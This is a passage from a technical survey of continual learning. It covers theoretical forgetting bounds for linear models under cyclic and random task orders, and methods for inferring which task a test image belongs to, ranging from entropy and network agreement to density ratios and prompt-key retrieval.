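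Other findings fit this pattern less well. Doan and colleagues concluded from a theoretical bound that more similar tasks cause more forgetting. Evron and colleagues reply that the bound was too loose to support this for two tasks seen once, although their own formula also gives more forgetting for more similar tasks after several cycles. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity was inconsistent across networks with different activation functions. In Korte and colleagues' experiment, where only the rule changed and the inputs stayed the same, making the tasks less alike raised the final error. The conflict formula would predict this, since a bigger disagreement means a bigger $\delta$.

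"Similar tasks" is therefore too vague to predict forgetting. Predicting it requires knowing whether the inputs or the answers are similar, whether one rule covers both, and how often the tasks have already alternated.

### Many tasks, in a cycle or in random order

With more than two tasks, the order of the tasks also matters. Evron and colleagues assume that some weights solve every task, that each task leaves part of the weights undetermined, and that training on each task continues until its error is zero. They scale the data and $w^*$ so that the squared error on a task is at most 1, and they measure forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far.

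If each task appears only once and the order is as harmful as possible, forgetting approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows. The two-task picture helps explain this for a sequence of single-input tasks in which each input is turned one degree from the last. Each step rotates the error $e$ by one degree and shortens it very slightly. After 90 steps, $e$ has turned from perpendicular to $x_1$ to lying along it but has kept 98.6% of its length, so the squared error on the first task is $0.97r^2$. If the model had gone straight from the first task to the last, whose inputs are at right angles, it would have forgotten nothing. Evron and colleagues make the average over all tasks high as well by placing most of the tasks near the first one.

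This result is worrying for a model that learns from camera footage as the seasons gradually change. Such slow drift can do the most damage to a linear model, and benchmarks that switch between unrelated tasks leave it out.

When $T$ tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting after $k$ steps is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and also at most $T^2(d - r_{\max})/(2k)$. Here $d$ is the number of weights and $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent directions that any one task's inputs cover. Both bounds hold once there have been more than $T$ cycles. They go to zero as $k$ grows, so a linear model that keeps cycling through compatible tasks eventually learns them all without replay or task inference.

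If the camera's year consists of twelve monthly tasks, the first bound guarantees nothing until it falls below 1, after 20,736 months, or 1,728 years. The second is better only if the tasks leave few directions undetermined. Both are upper limits on the worst case, and a typical stream should forget much less. But Evron and colleagues also construct cycles whose forgetting is at least $T^2/(24ek)$, where $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms, so any worst-case bound for cycles must depend to some extent on the number of tasks.

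#### Random orders

Drawing the tasks at random removes that dependence. In the 2022 paper, the bound for random orders was $9(d - \bar r)/k$, where $\bar r$ is the average number of directions that a task covers. This bound still grew with the number of weights, so it was nearly useless for large models. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) showed that fitting a whole linear task is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified objective. They could then use existing results about the final weights that gradient descent produces to obtain a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, whatever the number of weights.

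They also proved that even if $T$ compatible tasks appear only once each, in a shuffled order, the expected forgetting goes to zero as $T$ grows. This happens because shuffling makes a long run of slowly turning tasks unlikely.

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) soon proved a faster rate in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*. When tasks come in random order, their method's expected loss falls at a rate of $1/k$. The method penalizes moving the weights away from their previous values, and the penalty grows with each task. Stopping training early on each task has a similar effect. They also showed that no method can guarantee a rate faster than $1/k$ in random orders, because the learner cannot know about tasks it hasn't met.

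The penalty turned out to be unnecessary for the rate. Learning one-example linear tasks in turn is the same procedure as the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 algorithm for solving linear equations one at a time. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes how ChatGPT proved the optimal $1/k$ rate for the random-order version after Gemini suggested a connection to functional analysis but could not support it. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a simpler argument and an explicit bound on forgetting. On a scale where an untrained model's loss is at most ½, the expected forgetting after $k$ random linear tasks is at most $10/k$, or 0.01 after a thousand tasks, regardless of how many weights the model has or how many different tasks there are.

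A fixed cycle is sometimes better than a random order. If 128 tasks have perpendicular inputs, one pass through the cycle solves them all, while random draws need about 695 steps on average before every task has appeared. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) gives bounds for one-example tasks in a fixed cycle. The bounds depend on the angles between inputs, and the cycle beats the random order when most pairs are close to perpendicular. In an example from the 2022 paper, with 128 tasks in only two dimensions, the random order did better.

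Some learners can choose the order of their tasks. A robot might decide which room to practise in next, for example. The two-task formula suggests picking a task that differs from the last, since a larger angle removes more of the error. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested two such greedy rules, one of which always picks the remaining task with the largest current error. Both beat random orders on artificial regression tasks and on classification tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For the CIFAR-100 tasks, the model was a linear layer on top of a frozen network. But they also constructed tasks for which a single greedy pass forgets catastrophically. Letting the learner return to earlier tasks fixes this, with a guaranteed rate of $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$.

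### Why the guarantee does not extend to all networks

The theory so far relies on the geometry of linear models, where the weights that solve a task form a flat set. Moving to the nearest point of one such set after another brings the weights steadily closer to the sets' intersection. In a network with several layers, the sets are curved and may consist of separate pieces.

Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, show how little it takes for the process to fail. Their model has two input features and four weights, and its output is

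$$f(x) = (u_1^2 - v_1^2)\,x_1 + (u_2^2 - v_2^2)\,x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now the two features of a single input. There are two tasks with one example each. The examples are close to $(\tfrac19, 1)$ and $(\tfrac19, -1)$, and both belong to the positive class. The model could solve both tasks by relying on the first feature, which is positive in both examples. But that feature is small, so using it would require large weights. From a start at zero, the smallest change that solves the first task uses the second feature. The smallest change that solves the second task then reverses the sign given to that feature. The weights on the first feature never leave zero, and the model classifies one of the two examples wrongly forever.

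A linear model trained on nearly the same inputs would find the common solution, though slowly. The failure persists when the examples shift slightly, in any order of the tasks, so it does not depend on an unusual dataset. A similar construction works for random starting weights. For networks with smooth activation functions, Schliserman and colleagues guarantee convergence only when training starts close enough to a common solution. They suggest that a large pretrained model may start that close, because it often does fairly well on new tasks before any fine-tuning. That seems plausible, but it is hard to check how close a real model must start.

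### Streams in which classes return

In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on streams in which classes came back at different rates.

The first stream generator divides each step into $K$ slots and fills each slot with images of one class. Classes can recur in later steps, but always with new images. With ten classes and five steps, $K = 2$ gives the usual benchmark without repetition, and $K = 10$ puts every class in every step. Replay's advantage shrank as $K$ rose, although the other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. Learning without Forgetting, which keeps no old images, overtook replay on one of the two datasets when classes repeated often. Elastic weight consolidation worked best with a very weak penalty, and a strong one lowered its accuracy to that of a network trained without the penalty.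 Holding weights in place may suit such streams poorly, because repeated classes would refresh the weights anyway.

Hemati and colleagues tested longer streams of 500 steps, using the generator that the 2023 competition later adopted. Most classes first appeared in the first quarter of the stream. After that, each class had a 20% chance of appearing in any given step. Early on, the unprotected network's accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as the class was absent. Later the drops became smaller, and accuracy on absent classes tended to rise. The unprotected network was about 25 percentage points behind one with replay at step 100 and 7 points behind at step 500, because the network with replay had levelled off while the unprotected one was still improving.

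Hemati and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network's weights. The weights in the first three blocks changed a lot at the start of the stream and then settled, while those in the last two blocks kept changing. The early blocks probably hold general features that most classes can use, so learning new steps changes them little. Moving the weights part of the way towards their values ten steps later also reduced accuracy much less late in the stream than at the start.

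The conditions favored the shared network, though. With 100 classes and a 20% chance of return, about 20 classes appear in each step, and a class is absent for only four steps on average between appearances. The combination of classes also changes every time, so the stream is closer to shuffled data than to a year with two seasons. The experiment does not show how the camera's network would cope with months of winter training without a single summer picture.

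#### Tasks that rarely return

Hemati and colleagues tested unequal rates of return. Common classes appeared in every step after their first, while rare classes had only a 10% chance of appearing in each step. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 when 10% of the classes were rare and when 50% were. "Absent classes" are those the network has seen before but that are missing from the final step. They must all be rare, since common classes are always present.

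| Method | 10% rare: absent classes | 10% rare: all classes | 50% rare: absent classes | 50% rare: all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.0% | 40.8% |
| Replay, random sample of the stream | 11.4% | 57.7% | 20.5% | 45.6% |
| Replay, equal share per class | 30.9% | 59.5% | 35.7% | 52.0% |
| Replay, larger share for rare classes | 52.2% | 60.8% | 40.9% | 54.2% |

When 10% of classes were rare, the unprotected network had almost the same overall accuracy as the best method in the table, but it had forgotten nearly everything about the absent classes. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that repetition in the stream was enough to prevent forgetting. For the camera, the absent class might be a lynx that passes twice a year, which could be the animal the wardens most want to know about.

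Ordinary replay helped little, because a random sample of the stream contains few images of rare classes. Hemati and colleagues therefore gave more buffer space to classes that had appeared less often. This raised accuracy on absent classes from 11.4% to 52.2% without lowering overall accuracy. The method relies on counting class labels, so it needs those labels but does not have to infer a task. Counting them would not help if a rare rule returned with the same classes, as when a substitute warden with different rules comes on duty twice a year.

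#### Several networks and a vote

Hemati and colleagues later reported on the 2023 competition on repeated classes. The most successful entries trained several similar modules on different but overlapping sets of classes and combined their predictions, instead of relying on one set of shared weights.

One finalist's method, HAT-CIR, first used masks to reserve parts of a network for each step of the stream. The team dropped the masks for the final round because separate copies of the network worked better. The final version trained two new copies on each of the 50 steps. At test time, it scored each class by a weighted average over the most recent copies trained on that class, without trying to infer which step the image belonged to. Repetition makes this possible because a class that has returned several times has several networks to score it, each trained to distinguish it from a different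 set of classes.

The rules favoured this approach. Teams could not store images for replay, only up to 200 representations of them. They could use almost eight times the memory needed to train one network, and had unlimited computing time at the test stage. The result is therefore not evidence that a group of networks beats one shared network with ordinary replay.

Even with voting, two classes that never appeared in the same step are scored by different networks, and nothing in training makes those scores comparable. A copy trained on foxes and hares may give a deer a high score because it was never trained to tell deer from anything else. To reduce this problem, HAT-CIR first trains each copy to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, and then trains it to classify.

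## Choosing the task whose model is most confident or most likely

The most direct way for a learner that stores one module per task to choose among them is to try them all. It runs the test picture through every module, scores each result, and keeps the answer from the module with the best score. The forest camera's learner would run a picture of a fox through its summer and winter modules and compare the scores. The hard part is finding a score that shows whether the picture resembles the data a module trained on. The module's answer alone is poor evidence of that, because every module gives some answer to every picture.

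### The class within the task, and the task

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, break the problem into two factors. For class $j$ of task $k$,

$$P(j, k \mid x) = P(j \mid x, k)\; P(k \mid x).$$

The first factor is the probability of the class if the task is known, and the second is the probability of the task. If the winter module gives "hare" a probability of 95%, and winter has a probability of 60%, the probability of a winter hare is 57%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the overall loss (the negative log probability of the right answer) is the loss within the task plus the loss on the task's identity. Doing well on both parts is enough for a low overall loss, and Kim and colleagues prove that it is also necessary. This holds even for a single network that never computes the two factors, because its outputs imply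 a value for each.

They then connect the second factor to out-of-distribution detection. Suppose each module has a detector that estimates the probability $q_k(x)$ that $x$ belongs to its task. Dividing by the total gives task probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{q_k(x)}{\sum_i q_i(x)}.$$

Good detectors therefore produce good task inference, and the task probabilities can also serve as detectors. However, the detectors' errors add up. If every detector gives 95% probability to the correct answer, the right task gets a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 4 × 0.05), or 83%, when there are five tasks, and only 50% when there are twenty.

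To test the connection, Kim and colleagues kept the continual learning method fixed and changed the detector. The method was HAT, which learns a mask for each task and stops later training from changing the units that the mask marks as important. They tested it on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. One detector, ODIN, adjusts the outputs of a finished network. The other, CSI, changes the training by treating rotated copies of a task's images as examples from outside the task. They measured detection by the chance that a random image from the task gets a higher score from the detector than a random image from another task. Switching from ODIN to CSI raised this chance from 82.5% to 91.2%. Accuracy with the task unknown rose from 62.6% to 87.8%, while accuracy with the task given rose only from 96.7% to 98.7%, so nearly all of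 the gain came from the second factor, identifying the task.

#### When tasks share classes

The proofs assume that no input could belong to two tasks. The camera example violates this assumption because foxes appear in both seasons. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one dataset contains dogs, cats and tigers and the next contains dogs, computers and cars. They assign dogs to the first task, treat the later dog pictures as extra training data for that task, and leave only computers and cars in the second.

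Under this rule, a task that returns in full is not a new task, and its data should go to the old module. This is sensible when the labels keep their meaning, and the labels themselves reveal the overlap. But it means further training a module that methods like HAT deliberately protect from change. It also fails for the two wardens, because reassigning classes cannot separate their alarms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not show how to build a good detector, so the score must be chosen empirically.

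### Lowest entropy

The simplest score is the module's confidence. If a module gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ to its classes, the entropy of its output is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. If the summer module gives three animals 90%, 5% and 5%, its entropy is 0.57 bits. If the winter module gives three animals 50%, 30% and 20%, its entropy is 1.49 bits, so the learner uses the summer module.

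This rule is the one that von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning with Hypernetworks*, used to select among networks they did not store separately. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Theirs takes a short learned vector $e_t$ for each task and generates a full set of weights for that task. (Ehret and colleagues tested the same idea on the copy task.) While the hypernetwork learns task $T$, a penalty holds the weights it generates for earlier tasks in place:

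$$\frac{\beta}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left\| f(e_t, \Theta^*) - f(e_t, \Theta) \right\|^2.$$

Here $\Theta$ denotes the hypernetwork's own weights, $\Theta^*$ is a copy saved before the new task, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The learner stores the hypernetwork and one vector per task, plus the copy during training. It needs no old images, and the entropy rule requires no extra storage.

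On Split MNIST, accuracy was 99.8% when the learner was told the task and 69.5% when it chose the task whose predictions had the lowest entropy. On Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way, the drop was much smaller, from 97.6% to 91.8%, although there were ten tasks to choose from instead of five. Scrambled digits from two tasks have little in common, whereas in Split MNIST a 3 and an 8 belong to different tasks but share most of their strokes.

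The factorisation shows why this score fails when tasks are similar. Entropy depends only on the first factor, $P(j \mid x, k)$, but the learner uses it to estimate the second. The two are related only if modules give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which ordinary training does not ensure. A module trained to tell 2s from 3s can assign high probability to 3 when shown an 8. When two tasks have identical inputs, as with the wardens, both modules can be equally confident while giving opposite answers.

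Von Oswald and colleagues also ran the version of Split MNIST in which the five tasks share two labels, so a wrong module can still give the right label. The entropy rule scored 87.0% on this version. If it chose the wrong module about as often as before, those modules were right about 57% of the time, little better than chance. Unlike an ideal selector, the rule evidently did not confuse tasks mainly on inputs that both modules can handle.

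Roy, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions*, attribute the failures to overconfidence. They make several altered versions of the test image, average each module's predictions over them, and compute the entropy of the average. A module trained on the image's task should predict the same class for every version. Other modules may be just as confident in each prediction, but their predictions should vary between versions, so the average has higher entropy. The learner chooses the module with the lowest entropy and runs the original image through it. This improved their task inference and needs no stored examples, but it requires extra computation for every image. It can't help with two tasks whose modules both give consistent predictions.

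### Agreement among sampled networks

Entropy has a second flaw. Some pictures are ambiguous even within their own task, such as one of a distant animal in fog that might be a fox or a hare. The right module should give each answer about 50%, and the resulting high entropy counts against that module. Standard image datasets leave out most such pictures, so the problem rarely shows up in benchmarks.

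A learner can avoid it by keeping a distribution over networks for each task instead of one network. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera and colleagues, 2021) does this with a hypernetwork that generates a mean and a variance for every weight. At test time, the learner draws several networks from each task's distribution and compares their predictions. For the foggy picture, all the networks from the right task should give roughly 50% to each animal, so their predictions have high entropy but agree. On an unfamiliar picture, nothing in training forced the networks to agree, so ideally they give different answers. Under the agreement score, the learner picks the task whose networks agree most.

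Henning and colleagues first tried this on three tasks whose inputs were points in a plane. Each task had two classes, each a single cluster of points. When the task was given, every version scored at least 99.8%.

| Networks per task | Choosing by entropy | Choosing by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 44.9% | Not possible |
| A Gaussian for each weight | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| A more flexible distribution | 100% | 100% |

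With one network per task, confidence away from the training points was arbitrary, and a map of the plane showed regions of high certainty where there was no training data. A flexible distribution mostly gave high uncertainty away from the training points, as it should.

The hypernetwork stores all these distributions in no more parameters than a single ordinary network would have. But agreement fails on similar tasks, even with better distributions, because networks agree wherever their training data determined the answer. If two tasks cover the same kind of picture, both sets of networks agree on it. Diversity is also hard to obtain in large networks. In the experiments on photographs, the flexible distribution did worse than a single network per task, apparently because the method for fitting it did not scale.

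### What one image is worth

Henning and colleagues then measured how much accuracy the learner loses when it has to infer the task instead of being given it. They counted an image as wrong whenever the learner chose the wrong task, which makes the comparison stricter than many. Except where the table gives another method, the learner chose the task by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which worked better on the image benchmarks than agreement did.

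| Networks and evidence | Split MNIST: task given | Inferred | Split CIFAR-10: task given | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per task, one image | 99.7% | 70.9% | 93.8% | 54.8% |
| Gaussian weights, one image | 99.7% | 71.7% | 95.4% | 61.9% |
| Flexible distribution, one image | 99.8% | 71.9% | 92.8% | 52.0% |
| Gaussian weights, trained separately, one image | 99.8% | 68.4% | Not shown | Not shown |
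| Gaussian weights, 100 images of one task | 99.7% | 99.7% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Gaussian weights, with 100 stored inputs per task | 98.5% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 64.8% |

On Split CIFAR-10, inferring the task from one image lowered accuracy by 33.5 points. The matching rate must have been between 61.9% and 66.5%, because the right module misclassified at most 4.6% of the images.

Forgetting explains almost none of this gap. Accuracy with the task given was 95.6% straight after each task and 95.4% at the end. On Split MNIST, Henning and colleagues also trained a separate set of networks for each task, so that later training could not affect earlier networks. The gap between accuracy with the task given and with the task inferred was, if anything, slightly larger. A learner that forgot nothing would still have lost about 30 points by choosing the wrong task.

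Pooling 100 images that were known to share a task nearly closed the gap, as the two-Gaussian example suggests. The method only needs to choose correctly more often than chance on single images. A camera could pool an hour's pictures, although near-identical frames would add little evidence.

The single-image result is also well below what the data allow. A year later, Kim and colleagues reported 87.8% on the same benchmark, also from single images, using HAT with the CSI detector. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a 26-point gap is too big for architecture alone to explain. Most of the accuracy loss that Henning and colleagues measured seems to come from weak scores rather than from images that truly could belong to either task. Even on Split MNIST, shrinking the hidden layers from 400 units to 100 lowered the accuracy of single networks from 70.9% to 63.4% when the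 task was inferred, while accuracy with the task given stayed at 99.7%.

They also trained each task's networks to give uncertain predictions on inputs from other tasks, using 100 stored inputs from each. This helped a lot with digits but little with photographs, perhaps because 100 photographs cover so little of the variety within a task. After this training, agreement between a task's networks no longer works as a score, because they also agree on other tasks' inputs by all giving uncertain predictions.

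Even weak task inference can improve a shared network's accuracy. Elastic weight consolidation scored 20.0% on Split MNIST with a single output layer that grew with each task. It scored 47.7% with a separate output layer for each task and the entropy rule to choose among them.

### Reconstruction error and stored densities

Confidence is a substitute for the probability of the input under each task, which is what Bayes' rule uses. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code, gets closer to this probability. The code is too short to hold everything, so the network learns to keep what matters for the images it is trained on. Expert Gate (Aljundi et al., 2017) trains one autoencoder per task. At test time, each autoencoder rebuilds the image, and the learner picks the task whose copy differs least from the original. The learner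 has to store an extra network for every task, but no labels or images.

The more similar two tasks are, the less their autoencoders' errors differ, as a simple linear example shows. Suppose task A's inputs all lie along one direction and task B's along another, at an angle $\theta$, and each autoencoder can reproduce only the part of an input along its own task's direction. For an input of length 1 from B, B's autoencoder makes no error, and A's has a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. This error is 0.97 at 80° but only 0.03 at 10°, where modest noise in the input can give A's autoencoder the lower error.

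A real autoencoder may also reconstruct images from tasks it never trained on. One trained on varied summer foliage may copy edges and textures so well that it can reconstruct a plain field of snow, perhaps better than the winter autoencoder reconstructs a winter wood. The error then depends as much on how simple the image is as on which task it came from. Kim and colleagues report that Expert Gate reached 43.2% accuracy on Split MNIST, and they left it out of their main comparison because they considered it too weak.

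A cheaper alternative is to describe each task's data with a single Gaussian. Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning using a Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary of Weight Factors*, fit it to a network's internal features, because densities over raw pixels are expensive to learn. They store the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ of the features for each task, and choose the task that minimises

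$$\tfrac12 \log|\Sigma_t| - \log N_t + \tfrac12 (\phi(x)-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_t).$$

The first term corrects for how spread out the task is. The middle term makes a task more probable if it had more training examples $N_t$, so a summer task that has returned twice to the same module would start with an advantage. The last term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the picture's features $\phi(x)$ are from the centre of the task in units of the task's spread.

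They found this about as accurate as inferring the task with a full generative model. Similar tasks give overlapping Gaussians, which limits any density method. This method is also limited because the features for every task come from the network as it was after the first task. If the first task was to tell foxes from hares in summer, the network may have learned to ignore the background, which is what would separate summer from winter.

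### Likelihood ratio against the other tasks

Using the first task's features for every task has the advantage of putting all the densities on the same scale. If each module uses its own features, the scales differ, so a density of 0.3 in the summer module's feature space cannot be compared with 0.3 in the winter module's.

*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduces TPL, a method that compares each task with all the others inside that task's own feature space. TPL bases its score on the ratio $p_t(x)/p_{t^c}(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of task $t$ and $p_{t^c}$ is the average density of the remaining tasks. In continual learning, the remaining tasks are a short, known list, and a few stored examples of each are enough to estimate $p_{t^c}$. Ordinary out-of-distribution detection can't use such a ratio, because the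 alternative to a known class is everything else in the world.

Lin and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that it gives the most powerful test of whether an input belongs to one distribution or another. In their one-dimensional example, task $t$ follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other tasks together follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An input of 0 is more typical of task $t$ than an input of 1, but the other tasks' density at 0 is ten times that of task $t$. At 1 their density is practically zero, so an input of 1 almost certainly belongs to $t$.

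However, that argument is about comparing inputs for one task, and a learner at test time has to compare tasks for one input. With exact densities and equally common tasks, the ratio would choose the same task as the plain density, because the task with the highest density for an input is also the one whose rivals have the lowest average density. In practice, the ratio probably helps because both of its densities use the same feature space, so the scale of that space cancels and ratios from different modules can be compared.

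The calculation for one test picture goes as follows:

1. The picture goes through each task's module, which gives a set of features and a raw output for every class.
2. For each task, TPL computes the Mahalanobis distance from the features to the nearest class mean. The inverse of this distance is $S_{\text{MD}}$, which stands in for the log density of the task.
3. It then finds the distance $d$ to the fifth-nearest stored example from any other task. A large distance means that the picture is unlike the other tasks.
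4. The sum $\alpha S_{\text{MD}} + d$ is the estimated log ratio, with $\alpha$ setting the balance between the two terms.
5. TPL combines this with the module's largest raw output, so that a high value of either one raises the score, and converts the scores into task probabilities.
6. It multiplies each task probability by the class probabilities from that task's module, and the class with the highest product is the answer.

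The learner keeps a mean for every class, a covariance matrix for every task, and a buffer of 200 images for CIFAR-10 or 2,000 for larger datasets. Most of the experiments used adapters on a frozen vision model from earlier studies, trained on 611 ImageNet classes after the 389 that resembled the test data were removed. Averaged over five benchmarks, TPL reached 76.2%, compared with 81.3% for the same model trained on all classes at once. Plain HAT scored about 63%, which rose to 71.3% with only the ratio added and to 68.7% with only the largest raw output added. Halving the buffer lowered TPL's score by less than a point.

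When two tasks are alike, the ratio approaches 1 for both, so small errors in the estimates determine which one is chosen. The estimates for the other tasks rest on only 40 to 400 stored images per task, depending on the benchmark. A recurring task causes a more specific problem, because each TPL module also trains on the stored images of earlier tasks, under an extra label that means "other". If the camera's second summer gets its own module, the new pictures of foxes are labelled "fox" and the stored foxes from the first summer are labelled "other", so the module is trained to separate two sets of pictures that have no real difference. Lin and colleagues assume that no class appears in two tasks, and they leave streams with overlapping labels to future work.

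### Detection without stored examples

Keeping old images takes memory and may break privacy rules, so it matters how much they help. Some evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared 20 out-of-distribution detectors, using HAT to protect the modules in each case. The choice of detector hardly affected accuracy when the task was given, but when the task had to be inferred, accuracy rose almost linearly with the detection score, by 1.5 to 3.4 points per point of detection score, depending on the benchmark.

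Choosing the module with the highest class probability, a rule similar to the entropy rule, gave an average of 63.6%, while choosing the one with the largest raw output gave 69.0%. The results differ because the softmax function, which turns raw outputs into probabilities, discards their overall level. Adding 10 to every output of a module leaves its probabilities unchanged, yet high outputs are often a sign that the input is familiar. Kim and colleagues had found the same pattern with hypernetworks on Split CIFAR-10, where taking the largest raw output across all modules scored 53.4% and their entropy rule scored 49.3%. The best of the 20 detectors, ViM, uses both features and raw outputs and averaged 72.1%.

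Modules trained separately may produce raw outputs on different scales, which again makes them hard to compare. Kim and colleagues corrected this by fitting a multiplier and an offset for each task on a small set of stored images. This raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 45.7% to 51.7% on one of their benchmarks and by much less on the others. Lin and colleagues found that this correction made little difference to TPL.

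Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed the stored images. Their method, BUILD, trains an adapter and an output layer for each task on that task's data alone, and uses HAT's masks to protect earlier tasks. Its best score combines the Mahalanobis distance with an energy score, $\log \sum_j \exp f_j(x)$, where $f_j(x)$ is the raw output for class $j$. The energy score, like the largest raw output, keeps the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards. The learner still stores class means and covariances.

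They compared BUILD with MORE, an earlier method whose modules also train on stored images from other tasks as examples to reject. The table gives each method's best accuracy after the last task, along with TPL's results from Lin and colleagues, who used the same frozen model.

| Benchmark | BUILD, no stored images | MORE, stored images | TPL, stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 89.9% | 90.2% | 92.3% |
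| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.5% | 71.8% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 69.0% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | 66.3% | 63.6% | 68.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 64.6% | 62.0% | 67.2% |

BUILD matches MORE without keeping any images, and it trained in about half the time or less. The figures for both are slightly inflated, since each is the best of 16 combinations of score and detector on the test data. TPL does better throughout, and by seven points with 20 tasks, which suggests that stored examples still help when a method uses them to compare tasks. The experiments differed in the order of the classes and in some adapter sizes, so the smaller gaps may not reflect differences between the methods.

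Gupta and colleagues report more forgetting for BUILD than for the version of MORE that trains each module only once. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, accuracy on a task fell by an average of 8.6 points from when it was first learned to the end of the stream. The masks protect the old adapters, so most of this fall presumably comes from the growing number of modules that could be wrongly selected for an image.

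They also tested whether the scores could reject pictures of classes that no module had learned yet, which the camera would need to do to notice a third kind of season. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, BUILD's detection score for such classes was 81%. This means that when a picture from an unknown class was paired with one from a known class, the unknown one scored as more familiar about one time in five. Deciding during training whether a task is new or has returned calls for likelihood tests on whole stretches of data.

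Computation also limits these methods. Mehta and colleagues' method can infer the task with one pass through the first task's network, but the other scores need a pass through every task's module or autoencoder, and the agreement score needs several passes per task. Lin and colleagues point out that the modules can run in parallel, which keeps the time nearly constant, but the memory for intermediate features grows with the number of tasks. With hundreds of modules, looking up the right one by a stored key and running only that one becomes attractive.

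## Retrieving stored prompts and adapters by similarity

A learner can avoid running every module by storing a *key* with each one, a vector that acts as the module's address. In image models, the lookup usually works like this:

1. The picture goes through a frozen pretrained encoder with no prompt attached. The encoder's summary of the picture, typically a list of 768 numbers, is the *query* $q$.
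2. The learner compares the query with every stored key $k_t$ by cosine similarity, $\cos(q, k_t) = q \cdot k_t / (\|q\|\,\|k_t\|)$, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. It attaches the prompt with the most similar key and runs the picture through the encoder again, this time to classify it.

Comparing keys takes almost no compute, so a picture needs two passes through the network whether the learner has ten prompts or a thousand. The same lookup can select adapters, including those in language models. The disadvantage is that the learner selects a prompt without first testing how well the network handles the picture with any of them.

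### A shared pool or one prompt per task

*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) brought this lookup to continual learning with a method called L2P. All tasks share a pool of prompts, and L2P retrieves the few whose keys are most similar to each picture's query. The more similar two pictures are, the more prompts they should share. No prompt belongs to a particular task, so L2P needs no task identities even during training. If the learner knows when tasks change, L2P can also penalise prompts that earlier tasks used often, which steers a new task towards less-used ones. This would be a mistake for a returning task, because it would steer the second summer away from the prompts trained in the first.

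Every prompt in the pool stays trainable, so training on winter pictures can retrieve and overwrite a prompt needed for summer pictures. To prevent this, *DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published by the same group a year later, gave each task its own prompt and key, and added a small prompt that all tasks share. The learner is given the task's identity during training, so it always trains the right prompt. It looks up a task's prompt by similarity only at test time, when it can still retrieve the wrong one.

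They compared the two methods on Split ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes of objects in styles such as cartoons, graffiti and origami, divided at random into ten tasks of 20 classes. DualPrompt scored 68.1% and L2P 61.6%. The advantage of separate prompts may be smaller than this suggests. Gao, Cen and Chang (2024), in *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, reran both methods under their own settings and got 74.9% for DualPrompt and 74.6% for L2P. On StanfordCars, a dataset of 196 kinds of car, L2P scored 60.4% and DualPrompt 57.3%.

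### Why the keys of similar tasks lie close together

DualPrompt trains each task's key to maximize its average cosine similarity to that task's queries. The best key therefore points in the same direction as the average of those queries, each scaled to length 1. This objective does not push the keys of different tasks apart.

Averaging makes the problem worse when a task contains many classes. Suppose the encoder represents class $c$ by the vector $m + d_c$, where $m$ is common to all classes and $d_c$ is specific to one. Let all these parts have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. The key for a task with 20 classes points along

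$$m + \tfrac{1}{20}\sum_{c} d_c.$$

The common part still has length 1, but the specific part has shrunk to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. The keys of two such tasks have a cosine similarity of 0.95. A picture from the first task has a similarity of 0.72 to its own key and 0.69 to the other task's key, so a little variation between pictures is enough to make the wrong key the closer match.

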